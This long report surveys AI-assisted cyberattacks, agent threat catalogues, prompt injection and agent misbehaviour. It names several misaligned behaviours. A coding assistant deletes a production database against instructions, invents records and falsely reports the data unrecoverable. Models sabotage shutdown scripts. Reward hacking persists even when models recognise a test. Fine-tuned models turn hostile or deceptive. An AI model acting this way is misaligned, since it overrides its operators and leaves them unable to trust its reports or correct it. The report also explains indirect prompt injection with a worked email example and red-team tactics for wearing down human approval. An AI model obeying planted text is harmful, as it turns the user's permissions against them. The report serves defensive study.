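Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The agency says that the attacks exploit no new weaknesses and that the AI tools give attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked, yet it also describes the tools as "an uplift in capability".

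These statements are compatible. Attackers could always search for forgotten passwords and unprotected services, but most targets weren't worth the time a thorough search took. An agent can search exhaustively at low cost. The NCSC warns that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes. The dispute is therefore largely about what attackers could already do without agents. Agents speed up the work of an intelligence service that already has a large staff, but they give a person working alone a capacity closer to that of a team.

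It is harder to tell whether AI also gives attackers skills they lack. OpenAI has tended to describe modest gains. Its 2025 report found attackers fitting AI into their existing routines, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they typically combine it with traditional tools such as websites and social media accounts. Anthropic drew a bolder conclusion from 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026: orchestration, the ability to coordinate AI across an operation, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones, and technical skill no longer does. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of these accounts used AI for offensive tools such as malware. That figure covers only attackers Anthropic caught, and it doesn't show how many of them could have written the tools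 themselves.

Zero-days are software flaws unknown to those who could repair them. They are better evidence that AI adds to attackers' skill, because finding one has usually taken an expert. In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit held by criminals that it believed AI had helped to develop. The criminals planned to use it in a mass attack on a popular administration tool. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), their own errors probably interfered with the plan, and the vendor has since issued a patch. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* adds that the company may have prevented the attack by discovering the plan.

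According to Anthropic's September report, the group that included the two undergraduates ran agents that examined network equipment for flaws around the clock, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. One of the students had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, so the case is stronger evidence that AI makes skilled people more effective than that it replaces their skill.

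Unattended attacks by AI agents have so far relied heavily on known flaws. In November 2026 Google described a framework that wrote and launched exploits without human input. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) notes that the flaws already had patches. This fits an earlier NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities in unpatched systems.

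Nobody has properly measured how much more harm attackers cause with AI than without it. Anthropic tries to estimate this "uplift" in terms of speed, scale and depth, but that requires knowing what the same people would have done without Claude. ShinyHunters already had a reputation for large-scale data theft, so the amount of data its affiliate stole is weak evidence of uplift. The lone activist is a better example, because building a search engine over tens of millions of stolen and leaked records is a lot of engineering for one person.

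Past misuse may also be a poor guide to future misuse. None of the cyber cases in Anthropic's September report involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. In December 2026 the British agency warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation. This is consistent with its November finding about old weaknesses, which concerned the tools attackers were already using.

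### Evidence from the companies that sell the models

AI developers supply much of this evidence because they hold the logs. When attackers use Claude, Anthropic can see their instructions, which the victims normally cannot. But the company also has an interest in how attacks are described, because reporting a dangerous one makes its model look powerful and its staff look vigilant. Developers also see only their own services, as Anthropic acknowledged in 2025, and they may miss attackers who run open models elsewhere.

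Independent confirmation of these attacks is rare. Of the 289 attacks in *AI Hacking Incidents*, 201 are sourced to a single independent publisher and only 57 to two or more. The dataset grades 146 as "confirmed", but a statement from the model's developer, backed by the developer's own usage data, is enough for that grade.

Evidence about these attacks improved during 2026. Anthropic's September report, unlike the one on the 2025 campaign, includes indicators of compromise that others can check. Microsoft had already described one of the Russian group's methods of theft in July. In the autumn, victims and governments began to report attacks themselves. The European Commission confirmed in November that a publicly available AI tool had been used in an attack on its systems. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission detected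 the first signs on 22 October and took several services offline to protect them. Payroll, leave requests and other personnel services were reportedly disrupted for more than ten days. Investigators had found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data.

In Switzerland, four of the five confirmed attacks succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those got in without causing major disruption. Italy's incident response team directly observed agents breaking into many systems within a few hours.

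These accounts make it hard to dismiss agent attacks as marketing by AI companies. They are less useful for judging how autonomous the agents were, because a victim sees what reaches its network and has to infer whether a person or an agent decided to send it. Nor can they be used to calculate a success rate, because the Swiss organisations came forward voluntarily and a company that never noticed a failed attack had nothing to report. The Hacker News notes that the Swiss agency first said agents had compromised the victim in every known case, and did not explain why the count changed.

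### The same skills in defence

Anthropic argues in its 2025 report that companies should go on releasing models that people can misuse in this way because the same abilities are crucial for defence. Its own investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the campaign. Brundage and colleagues had already argued in 2018 that a program for finding software vulnerabilities can be used for both attack and defence, so researchers may be unable to build one that is useful only for defence.

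Attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to repair it and then get the repair onto every affected machine. In a post covered by The Record, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers flaws that had stayed hidden for years. The agency's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that an agent may crash the systems it works on, which hurts a defender but does little harm to an attacker.

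David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. Futurescot reports that the agency hopes to narrow this gap with planned "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect and contain breaches in real time.

The argument from defence is a good reason to give strong models to people who protect systems, but a weaker reason to give them to everyone at the same time. Still, holding back one company's model has limited effect when, as the NCSC reports, attackers combine free hacking frameworks with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers.

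Much of the available defence doesn't depend on AI. The agency says established security practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen in these attacks. The activity of current frameworks is also easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that later ones may be harder to detect.

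## Catalogues of attacks on agents and of agent failures

Most of the attackers in these cases ran their own agents. An attacker can also take control of somebody else's agent, as the Russian-speaking criminal did with an AI vendor's testing system. Several organisations have published catalogues of the ways this can happen. All of the catalogues include prompt injection, and some also include failures that no attacker causes.

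### How planted text becomes an action

A language model reads the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the web page the agent has just opened as one sequence of text. In the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, Hamin and co-authors trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a website passes a visitor's text to its database and the database runs part of it as a command.

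Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database's formal language lets them keep commands and data apart. With English prompts, developers can label untrusted text and train models to give it less weight, but according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, there is no reliable way to mark some of the text as commands and the rest as data.

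Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types the instruction to the model, and indirect when the attacker leaves it in an email, document or web page for an agent to read. The indirect form is harder to notice because the user is honest and may never see the planted text.

Suppose an office manager has an agent that reads email and keeps the team calendar. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, a review of published attacks, divide an attack into stages, which would look like this:

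1. Insertion: a stranger emails the office a catering offer. One line is addressed to any AI assistant that reads the message, and asks it to move Thursday's team lunch to Friday.
2. Exposure: the manager asks the agent to summarise the morning's mail. The harness fetches the messages and adds their text to what the model reads.
3. Interpretation: the model takes the stranger's line for part of its task.
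4. Action: the model writes a tool call that changes the calendar. The harness executes it, because the manager has allowed the agent to edit the calendar.
5. Persistence: if the agent keeps notes between sessions, it may also record that team lunches are on Fridays.

A sixth stage, in which somebody detects the attack and repairs the damage, begins when half the team turns up on Thursday.

The ordinary software in this case worked as designed. The mail server delivered a message, and the calendar accepted a valid request from an authorised account, so the logs look normal. The stranger caused that request without having access to the calendar.

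The stranger could get the same result without giving an instruction. If the email falsely said that the restaurant was closing on Thursday, a helpful agent might move the lunch on its own initiative. A filter that looks for planted commands wouldn't catch this email. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that search for information and write reports, points out that the idea of prompt injection doesn't cover this kind of manipulation.

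### Five catalogues

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks on generative AI mainly by the attacker's aim: to make the system unavailable, to make it work against its purpose (an integrity violation), to extract private information, or to get around restrictions on its use. It then records what the attacker has to control, such as the training data or a web page that the system will read. Indirect prompt injection appears under availability, integrity and privacy because it can serve all three aims. The section on agents is two paragraphs long and describes research on their security as "still in its early stages".

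MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a matrix of attacks on AI systems. It lists tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage of an attack, and the techniques that serve each tactic, with accompanying case studies and mitigations. ATLAS grew out of a matrix that Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations produced in 2020, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). Agents are a recent addition. In 2025 MITRE worked with the security company Zenity to add 14 techniques and sub-techniques for attacking them. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) describes a broader project that contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques.

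Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to test them, organised its April 2025 *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* around failures instead of attackers. The taxonomy used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which analysts ask how a system could fail and what would follow. It separates safety failures from security failures, and failures new to agents from known failures that agents make worse.

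Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) added seven categories. One reason was OpenClaw, the platform behind the Australian gym booking. An audit shortly after its launch in January 2026 found 512 vulnerabilities, and its marketplace contained 336 malicious add-ons. The new categories include attacks through images on a screen that the agent operates, and agents that reveal how they are built. Such disclosure from a chatbot is mostly embarrassing, but an attacker can use an agent's list of tools to plan the next step.

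The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of software risks, released a Top 10 for agents in December 2025. The table lists its categories and the cases named in the announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025).

| Category | What goes wrong | Case named at launch |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
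| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent uses permitted tools in harmful ways | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with authority it should not have | None |
| ASI04 Supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside component alters the agent's behaviour | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False content steers the agent's later tasks | Gemini memory attack |
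| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges or alters messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through linked agents | None |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent | None |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Replit |

EchoLeak is similar to the lunch case but more serious. An email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant use the victim's permissions to send out private data, without the victim clicking anything.

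These categories overlap. According to Help Net Security, OWASP connects prompt injection with six of the ten. Planted text can lead to a hijacked goal, a misused tool or a poisoned memory. The list is easy to remember, but it mixes causes with effects.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), deal with this by classifying each attack along several dimensions. They list seven goals, from data theft to fraud, and the surfaces where an attack can enter, such as prompts, tools, memory and other agents. They also describe five paths an attack can take through the system. The caterer's email enters through the prompt surface and follows the path from outside content through the model to a tool. The attack's goal is to subvert the agent's integrity, and perhaps to use privileges that the stranger lacks.

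The survey also proposes a measure called privilege-escalation distance. It treats the agent's system as a graph, with *U* as the set of untrusted inputs and *Π* as the set of privileged actions. The distance is the length of the shortest path from any input in *U* to any action in *Π*:

PED = min dist(*u*, *π*), for *u* in *U* and *π* in *Π*

In the lunch case, one way to draw the path is from the email to the model, then to the calendar tool, then to the changed calendar, which gives a distance of 3. If the harness has to ask the manager to approve each change, the distance rises to 4. A larger distance means more barriers, but not necessarily good ones, because every step counts as one by default, even if the manager approves requests without reading them.

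### What agents add

An agent with memory can carry a planted instruction into later tasks, whereas a chatbot without memory loses it when the conversation ends. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* distinguishes between poisoning an agent's lasting memory and poisoning a thread, meaning the earlier messages in one conversation. Microsoft found that a single successful injection was enough to plant instructions that persisted across sessions. In the lunch case, deleting the caterer's email would not help if the agent had already saved a note about Fridays.

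The delay also makes testing harder. Truong-Le and colleagues collected 34 attacks on memory and document stores, and 31 of them take effect only when the agent later retrieves the planted content, so a test that ends after one exchange would miss them. The problem may grow, because developers increasingly adapt agents by adding to their memory instead of retraining the model. Sotiropoulos (2026) observes in *Agentic Security* that this moves risks that used to arise in a controlled training process into systems that are already running.

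Tool misuse is difficult to block with permissions alone, because the agent may already have permission for everything it does. In an example from Sotiropoulos's slides, an agent's job includes deleting records and sending email, and it has a tool that accepts requests in ordinary language to clean out old items. An attacker gets the agent to treat valid records as old, and the agent deletes them and emails a summary to an outsider.

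Tools can also contain planted text. An agent chooses a tool by reading its description, so a malicious supplier can put an instruction there without changing any code. Many agents now connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and often load them from third parties. Help Net Security describes an MCP package, postmark-mcp, that had fifteen clean versions before a single added line began sending data out. Checking the package only when installing one of the clean versions would not have revealed the later change.

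Borrowed identity is the confused deputy problem among agents that pass work to each other. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a coding assistant whose powerful GitHub access token leaks to a less privileged agent during a handover. An attacker who can send requests to that second agent can then have it delete a private repository or make it public. Microsoft describes a related failure in which a compromised agent claims a role it doesn't have, and the agent that assigns the work grants it more permissions without checking.

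Failures can spread between agents without stolen credentials. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, a security agent mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack. The organisation's other agents trust its alert and start shutting down services, causing an outage. The false alert may come from an attacker or from the agent's error. Either way, each agent responds sensibly to the message it receives, so checking the agents one at a time may not reveal the problem.

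The category of rogue agents is the least settled. OWASP's main example is a 2025 incident in which, according to Help Net Security, a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing. It also invented thousands of records and falsely reported that nobody could restore the data. No attacker was involved. The permission model failed because the ban on changes was only an instruction, and the assistant still had the access to make them.

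OWASP's descriptions of the category differ. The announcement uses the phrase "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". The short definition in Sotiropoulos's slides covers "compromised or malicious agents", while a later slide has "misaligned or compromised". PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* explains that the category covers an agent's behaviour after it begins to diverge, whatever the cause. The category therefore combines two kinds of event that NIST, NSA and CISA separate in their definition of a control incident.

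There is a good argument for combining catalogues of attacks and of failures, since the same limits on permissions protect against both. OWASP concludes that the people responsible for safety and for security should not work in separate teams. But investigators need to know whether there was an attacker. If somebody planted an instruction, the organisation has to find it and remove it from every agent that read it. If nobody did, the same model may repeat the behaviour elsewhere, so the organisation needs to tell its developer.

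### The same lunch in each catalogue

The agent could also move the lunch to Friday without any planted text. The manager again asks only for a summary of the mail, but the agent notices that Thursday looks busy and moves the lunch to be helpful.

| Catalogue | A stranger's email makes the agent move the lunch | The agent moves the lunch with no attacker |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Indirect prompt injection, as an integrity violation | No place: outside the taxonomy's scope |
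| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, and context poisoning if the agent saves a note | No place: techniques describe what adversaries do |
| Microsoft | Prompt injection through outside content, possibly goal hijacking | A safety failure |
| OWASP | ASI01, with ASI02 for the use of the calendar | ASI10 at a stretch |
| Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Integrity goal, prompt surface, path from content to tool | No attack category, but their unsafe action rate could count it |

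All five can describe the email attack, but they suit different jobs. ATLAS helps a security team identify which stage of an attack it has detected, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun's paths are better for finding the next point at which to block it. NIST's terms help describe what the attacker damaged but give little detail about tools. OWASP's list is a good agenda for a first meeting. Microsoft's is the best for reviewing a design before anyone has attacked it, because its analysis starts from what could fail.

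The catalogues differ much more on failures that involve no attacker. Hamin and co-authors expressly exclude flaws that cause failures outside adversarial use. The index to their taxonomy lists "misaligned outputs", but under integrity violations, which they define as something an attacker does. ATLAS also describes its techniques as actions by adversaries. Its entry on context poisoning, for instance, begins with what "adversaries may attempt", so it would not cover an agent that filled its own memory with false notes, even though that agent could end up in the same condition.

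Microsoft's scheme covers the second version of the lunch example most clearly, because half of the original scheme concerns safety. The seven categories Microsoft added in 2026 focus on security instead. Six describe what an adversary or a compromised agent does, and the seventh, disclosure of an agent's architecture, matters mainly because it helps attackers.

The agent that rearranged a lunch could fit in two categories of OWASP's list. One is cascading failures, which can start from a "single fault" that need not be malicious, but they involve other agents and the lunch case has none. The other is rogue agents, but "rogue" is a strong word for this agent and would suit the gym agent better. The list has no milder category for an agent that is neither hijacked nor deceptive but does more than its user asked. OWASP's older list for language-model applications comes closer with "excessive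 agency", which covers systems with too much freedom to act.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's classification has the same gap, although their metrics partly fill it. Their five adversary classes are all attackers, insiders or compromised services, and the insider class covers a developer's honest mistakes but not the agent's. Their privilege-escalation distance doesn't cover the moved lunch either, because it is measured from an untrusted input and the agent was acting on a trusted request. Their "unsafe action rate" is the share of test scenarios, including harmless ones, in which the agent breaks a policy. It would count the moved lunch if the policy forbids calendar changes that the user didn't request. They also measure how often an agent acts outside its assigned role, and suggest that a high rate may indicate drift or a badly specified task as well as compromise.

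A security team that relies only on attack catalogues could test an agent thoroughly and still never check how it behaves when nobody is attacking it. Schemes that sort dangers by cause, such as Yampolskiy's, include accidents but are less useful for tracing how a cause leads to its effect.

### How much rests on real incidents

A catalogue can include a threat that nobody has demonstrated against an agent, as *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) points out. NIST's taxonomy is based on a literature review, conversations with experts and the authors' own research, so it mainly shows what researchers have studied. Microsoft describes the first version of its catalogue as "largely forward-looking". That version drew on interviews with practitioners, threat modelling across the company and some early experience.

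Microsoft based its update on twelve months of attacking deployed agents. The most consistently exploited weakness was human approval. Testers wore people down with repeated requests for consent, or divided an action into steps that seemed too minor to need review. This is a concern because the Australian Signals Directorate recommended human approval after the gym booking. Prompt injection through outside content remained the most reliable way to gain access. Microsoft gives no numbers for the frequencies it rates "high" and "very high", and says that the tests falsified some of its predictions but not which ones. Red-team results also show what works for skilled testers, which may differ from what criminals choose to do.

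ATLAS is more transparent about its evidence. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) describes a field, added in October 2025, that records the maturity of each technique. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a realistic test, and "realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. A defender with little time can start with the realized techniques. The number of techniques in the matrix is a poor guide to danger. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, it grew from 66 to 84 between October and November 2025, and it is unlikely that attackers invented all 18 additions in that time.

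Dehghantanha and Homayoun also grade their evidence, but their grades help readers judge whether a result is reproducible. Peer-reviewed work with published code or formal proofs gets an A, and an industry report gets a D. An attack shown only in a laboratory can therefore rank far above a company's account of a real break-in. They found that defences against attacks that spread between agents rest largely on C-grade evidence, meaning preprints and other non-archival work.

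The agentic Top 10 combines expert opinion with selected incidents. OWASP (2025) reports that more than 100 people contributed. At launch, Sotiropoulos and colleagues wrote of all ten categories that "these are not theoretical risks", but they named a case for only six. Some of those cases were demonstrations, such as the AutoGPT case, which was the work of the security research firm Positive Security.

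Help Net Security reports that OWASP's 2025 survey of agent security listed plausible threats, while the 2026 edition links nearly every category of risk to published software flaws, suppliers' advisories and breach reports. In one case from March 2026, an attacker's automated agent obtained the publishing token for LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent frameworks to language models. Backdoored versions were available for about three hours, during which there were nearly 47,000 downloads. Coding agents account for 28 of the 53 projects that OWASP tracks, so the data are less informative about agents that handle customers or payments.

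The catalogues are also not fully independent of one another. Apostol Vassilev, first author of NIST's taxonomy, sits on the expert board that reviewed OWASP's list, together with two leaders of Microsoft's AI red team and Zenity's chief technology officer. Microsoft helped create the forerunner of ATLAS. Dehghantanha and Homayoun used documents from OWASP, NIST and MITRE as sources. Agreement among the five is reassuring about the vocabulary, but it should not count as five separate confirmations that a threat is common.

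Independent researchers may also divide the same literature differently. Truong-Le and colleagues had two people extract attacks separately from 98 sources. Together they produced 367 distinct records, but only 164 appeared in both sets. For the shared records with complete labels, the two chose the same main class 79% of the time. People often disagree about what counts as an attack, but once they agree, they can apply the categories fairly consistently. After resolving the differences, the team settled on 284 attacks. The largest class was attacks through tools, with 70, followed by prompt injection, with 57. Truong-Le and colleagues caution that these figures reflect published work and not how often attacks happen. They also excluded ordinary model errors, so their count omits failures that involved no attacker.

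OWASP compared expert opinion with incident records for its separate list of risks in language-model applications. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incident records for the August 2026 edition from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort. Practitioners had ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, but relatively few of the recorded incidents involved it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

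The experts may be overestimating prompt injection because it is easy to demonstrate. The records also probably understate it. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in particular products, whereas prompt injection exploits a general property of language models. And an organisation that finds a changed calendar or a deleted file will see a valid action by its own agent, and may never look for the email that caused it.

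## Why an agent's behaviour is hard to predict

An agent can change a calendar because somebody planted an instruction in an email, but agents also do unexpected things when nobody has interfered with them. People call such behaviour unpredictable, and they can mean at least four different things:

1. Random variation: an agent gets the same task twice and does different things.
2. Unforeseen routes: the goal is known, but the agent reaches it in a way nobody expected, as the gym agent did.
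3. Unforeseen traits: training gives a model goals or habits that its developers did not plan.
4. Group effects: agents that behave acceptably alone produce a bad result together.

A test that detects one source of unpredictability can miss another. For example, repeating a test many times reveals random variation, but if only one agent takes part, it doesn't reveal behaviour that arises when agents interact.

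### Same task, different results

Language models normally choose each piece of text partly at random. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely continuation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of a set of web research and simulated customer service tasks, with the temperature at zero wherever they could set it. Results still varied, partly because tiny rounding differences in a model's arithmetic can depend on how busy the server is.

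The consistency score for each task was (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36, because its user can't tell whether the next run will succeed. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and two years of progress in accuracy had brought only small gains in overall reliability. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order.

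In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent running a Claude Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 at least once, but only 12 every time. A benchmark that ran each task once could have counted any of the other 12 as a success.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines chance, ambiguous instructions and changes of plan between runs as sources of variation in an agent's behaviour. Ambiguous instructions can also make an agent appear to have a hidden motive. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which researchers gave models a series of problems and told them to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Other researchers later found that the sabotage largely stopped when the instructions made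 clear that shutdown took priority over the problems.

### Can anyone predict a more capable agent?

Yampolskiy argued in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its final goals. His proof is short:

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
2. Suppose that some person could accurately predict its decisions.
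3. That person could then make the same decisions.
4. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
5. This contradicts the definition, so no such person exists.

Yampolskiy's argument works if prediction means getting every decision right without help, but it is much weaker against partial prediction. A weak chess player can often guess that a grandmaster will recapture a piece, without having a grandmaster's skill. A person could also run a copy of the system on the same inputs and see what it decides, which takes no special intelligence, though random variation would make this less reliable. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, but his proof does not show how accurate imperfect prediction can be.

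The proof also doesn't explain why present agents surprise people. A competent hacker could have foreseen everything the gym agent did, but its user hadn't thought about it. Yampolskiy quotes a similar point from the AI alignment website Arbital: a system less competent than a human overall may still be unpredictable if it searches among options that humans handle badly. This ordinary lack of foresight is a bigger problem for most organisations than the theorem.

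IBM's developers did not know which moves their chess computer, Deep Blue, would make, but they could predict that it would try to win. The stronger a chess program is, the more confident an observer can be about the result of the game, even if its individual moves become harder to guess. Such predictions depend on knowing what the system is trying to achieve. Deep Blue's goal was easy to know, but an agent's developers may have specified its goal badly or trained it towards one they did not intend.

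An observer can also set bounds on a system's behaviour without predicting it. Deep Blue was never going to move a rook diagonally, because the rules of chess don't allow it. Permissions can limit an agent in the same way, and would have protected the deleted database. But the rules of chess are complete and known to everyone, whereas what an agent can do on a computer network also depends on every software flaw and forgotten password. Permissions therefore limit an agent only as reliably as the system enforces them.

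Yampolskiy thinks that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, but that people can still build safer AI because they can predict some things about the systems they design.

### A perfect score for bad work

Most work has no goal as exact as checkmate, so developers train models on a substitute that a computer can measure. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that for coding agents the substitute is usually a set of hidden tests, and passing them counts as solving the task.

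Suppose a shop asks an agent to write a program that calculates postage, and the tests check parcels of 1, 2 and 5 kilograms. The agent writes a program that gives the correct price for those three weights and zero for any other, so it passes every test but charges nothing for a 3-kilogram parcel. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The designers knew the agent would try to pass the tests, but they didn't expect it to do so without calculating postage.

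The shop could fix this particular problem by testing other weights, but it would then have to wonder what else the tests leave out.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that rates of reward hacking ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, notes that the related model DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of only 0.6% on the same test. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores, so the comparison suggests that this kind of training encourages reward hacking. However, the comparison covers only one family of models, and the survey warns against pooling rates from different tests.

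A zero on one benchmark is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave on other tasks. In November 2026, *Coding or Cheating?* still found reward hacking in leading coding models. Some of the models identified their environment as a test and continued reward hacking.

### Bad code and broader misbehaviour

In February 2025, Jan Betley of the non-profit Truthful AI and co-authors reported that a model trained to write bad code also gave hostile answers on unrelated subjects, which a developer would not expect from that training. They called this emergent misalignment.

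Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned finished models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a small, specialised dataset. This one consisted of 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw, and nothing in the data indicated that the code was insecure. When the researchers then asked ordinary questions, the replies included a statement that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion to take expired medication as a cure for boredom.

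After fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Without the fine-tuning, it almost never did. The fine-tuned model still refused to provide a recipe for napalm, so the training had not simply removed its safeguards. Models trained to stop refusing harmful requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the fine-tuned GPT-4o. Size also seemed to matter. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo was less affected, and GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless asked for code.

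Others soon reproduced the effect. One group reached 40% by training models on bad advice about subjects such as medicine and finance. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the effect after training on bad advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, in which the model saw no examples of bad answers and was only rewarded for giving them.

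Wang and colleagues looked for a cause of misalignment by comparing GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They found a pattern, or feature, associated with toxic characters, which they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same with four openly available models, and induced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening single features. They linked the features to web pages about villains and domination. On this account, the model learned such characters from its original training text, and the bad examples used in fine-tuning activated one of them.

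Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close prompts were to the harmful training examples in the original model's internal representation. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Prompts that told a model to act as an evil character produced no such pattern. Changing only the format of the training data, for example by rewriting advice as code, roughly halved the effect.

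This work helps explain the trait, but it would be of limited use to a company that buys a model. The measurement requires the training data, which the buyer seldom has. It also predicts where misalignment will appear once somebody has trained a model on harmful data, but it can't identify in advance an unsuspected dataset that will cause misalignment.

Graham and colleagues raise a different doubt about the persona. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and asked it 20 times who it was. The answers fell into five incompatible identities, while the ordinary GPT-4.1 took the same position every time. It is hard to attribute a stable hostile goal to a model that can't keep to one identity. The fine-tuned model also scored 16 percentage points lower on a test of school mathematics, so some of its bad answers may reflect damage from the training.

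The size of the emergent misalignment effect remains uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, but notes that the measured rate can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. Reversals of the effect are also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code by training it on about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery in its own experiments, but traces most of it to differences in the length of the training answers.

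In most of these experiments the researchers deliberately chose harmful training data, so the rates do not estimate how often ordinary models misbehave. In an experiment closer to normal development, Wang and colleagues trained a model that hacked its rewards on real coding tasks. It did not become broadly misaligned, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, which would concern a security team more than strange opinions about humanity.

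### Agents in groups

Problems can also arise between agents, for example when one agent's false alert leads others to shut down services. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied agents that competed for shared resources, passed work along a chain or made decisions together. Without being instructed to, the groups failed in ways that safeguards on individual agents did not prevent. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) cites an experiment in which a population of agents settled on shared conventions and developed a collective bias that the agents had not shown in isolation.

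Many of these results come from simulations, where researchers choose how the agents communicate. Real deployments mix products from different companies, as in the 2010 trading crash, so no single developer can test the whole group. Even a developer's own agents can behave in ways it didn't expect, as when agents coordinated with each other during OpenAI's tests.

### Random and consistent errors

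If an agent fails in an important task, it may have pursued the wrong goal or simply blundered. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. The study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. It gave models the same question or task at least 30 times and split their error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part, which an agent's average result still contains. Variance is the part that changes from run to run. The study's main measure is the share of error that comes from variance:

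Error-incoherence = variance / error

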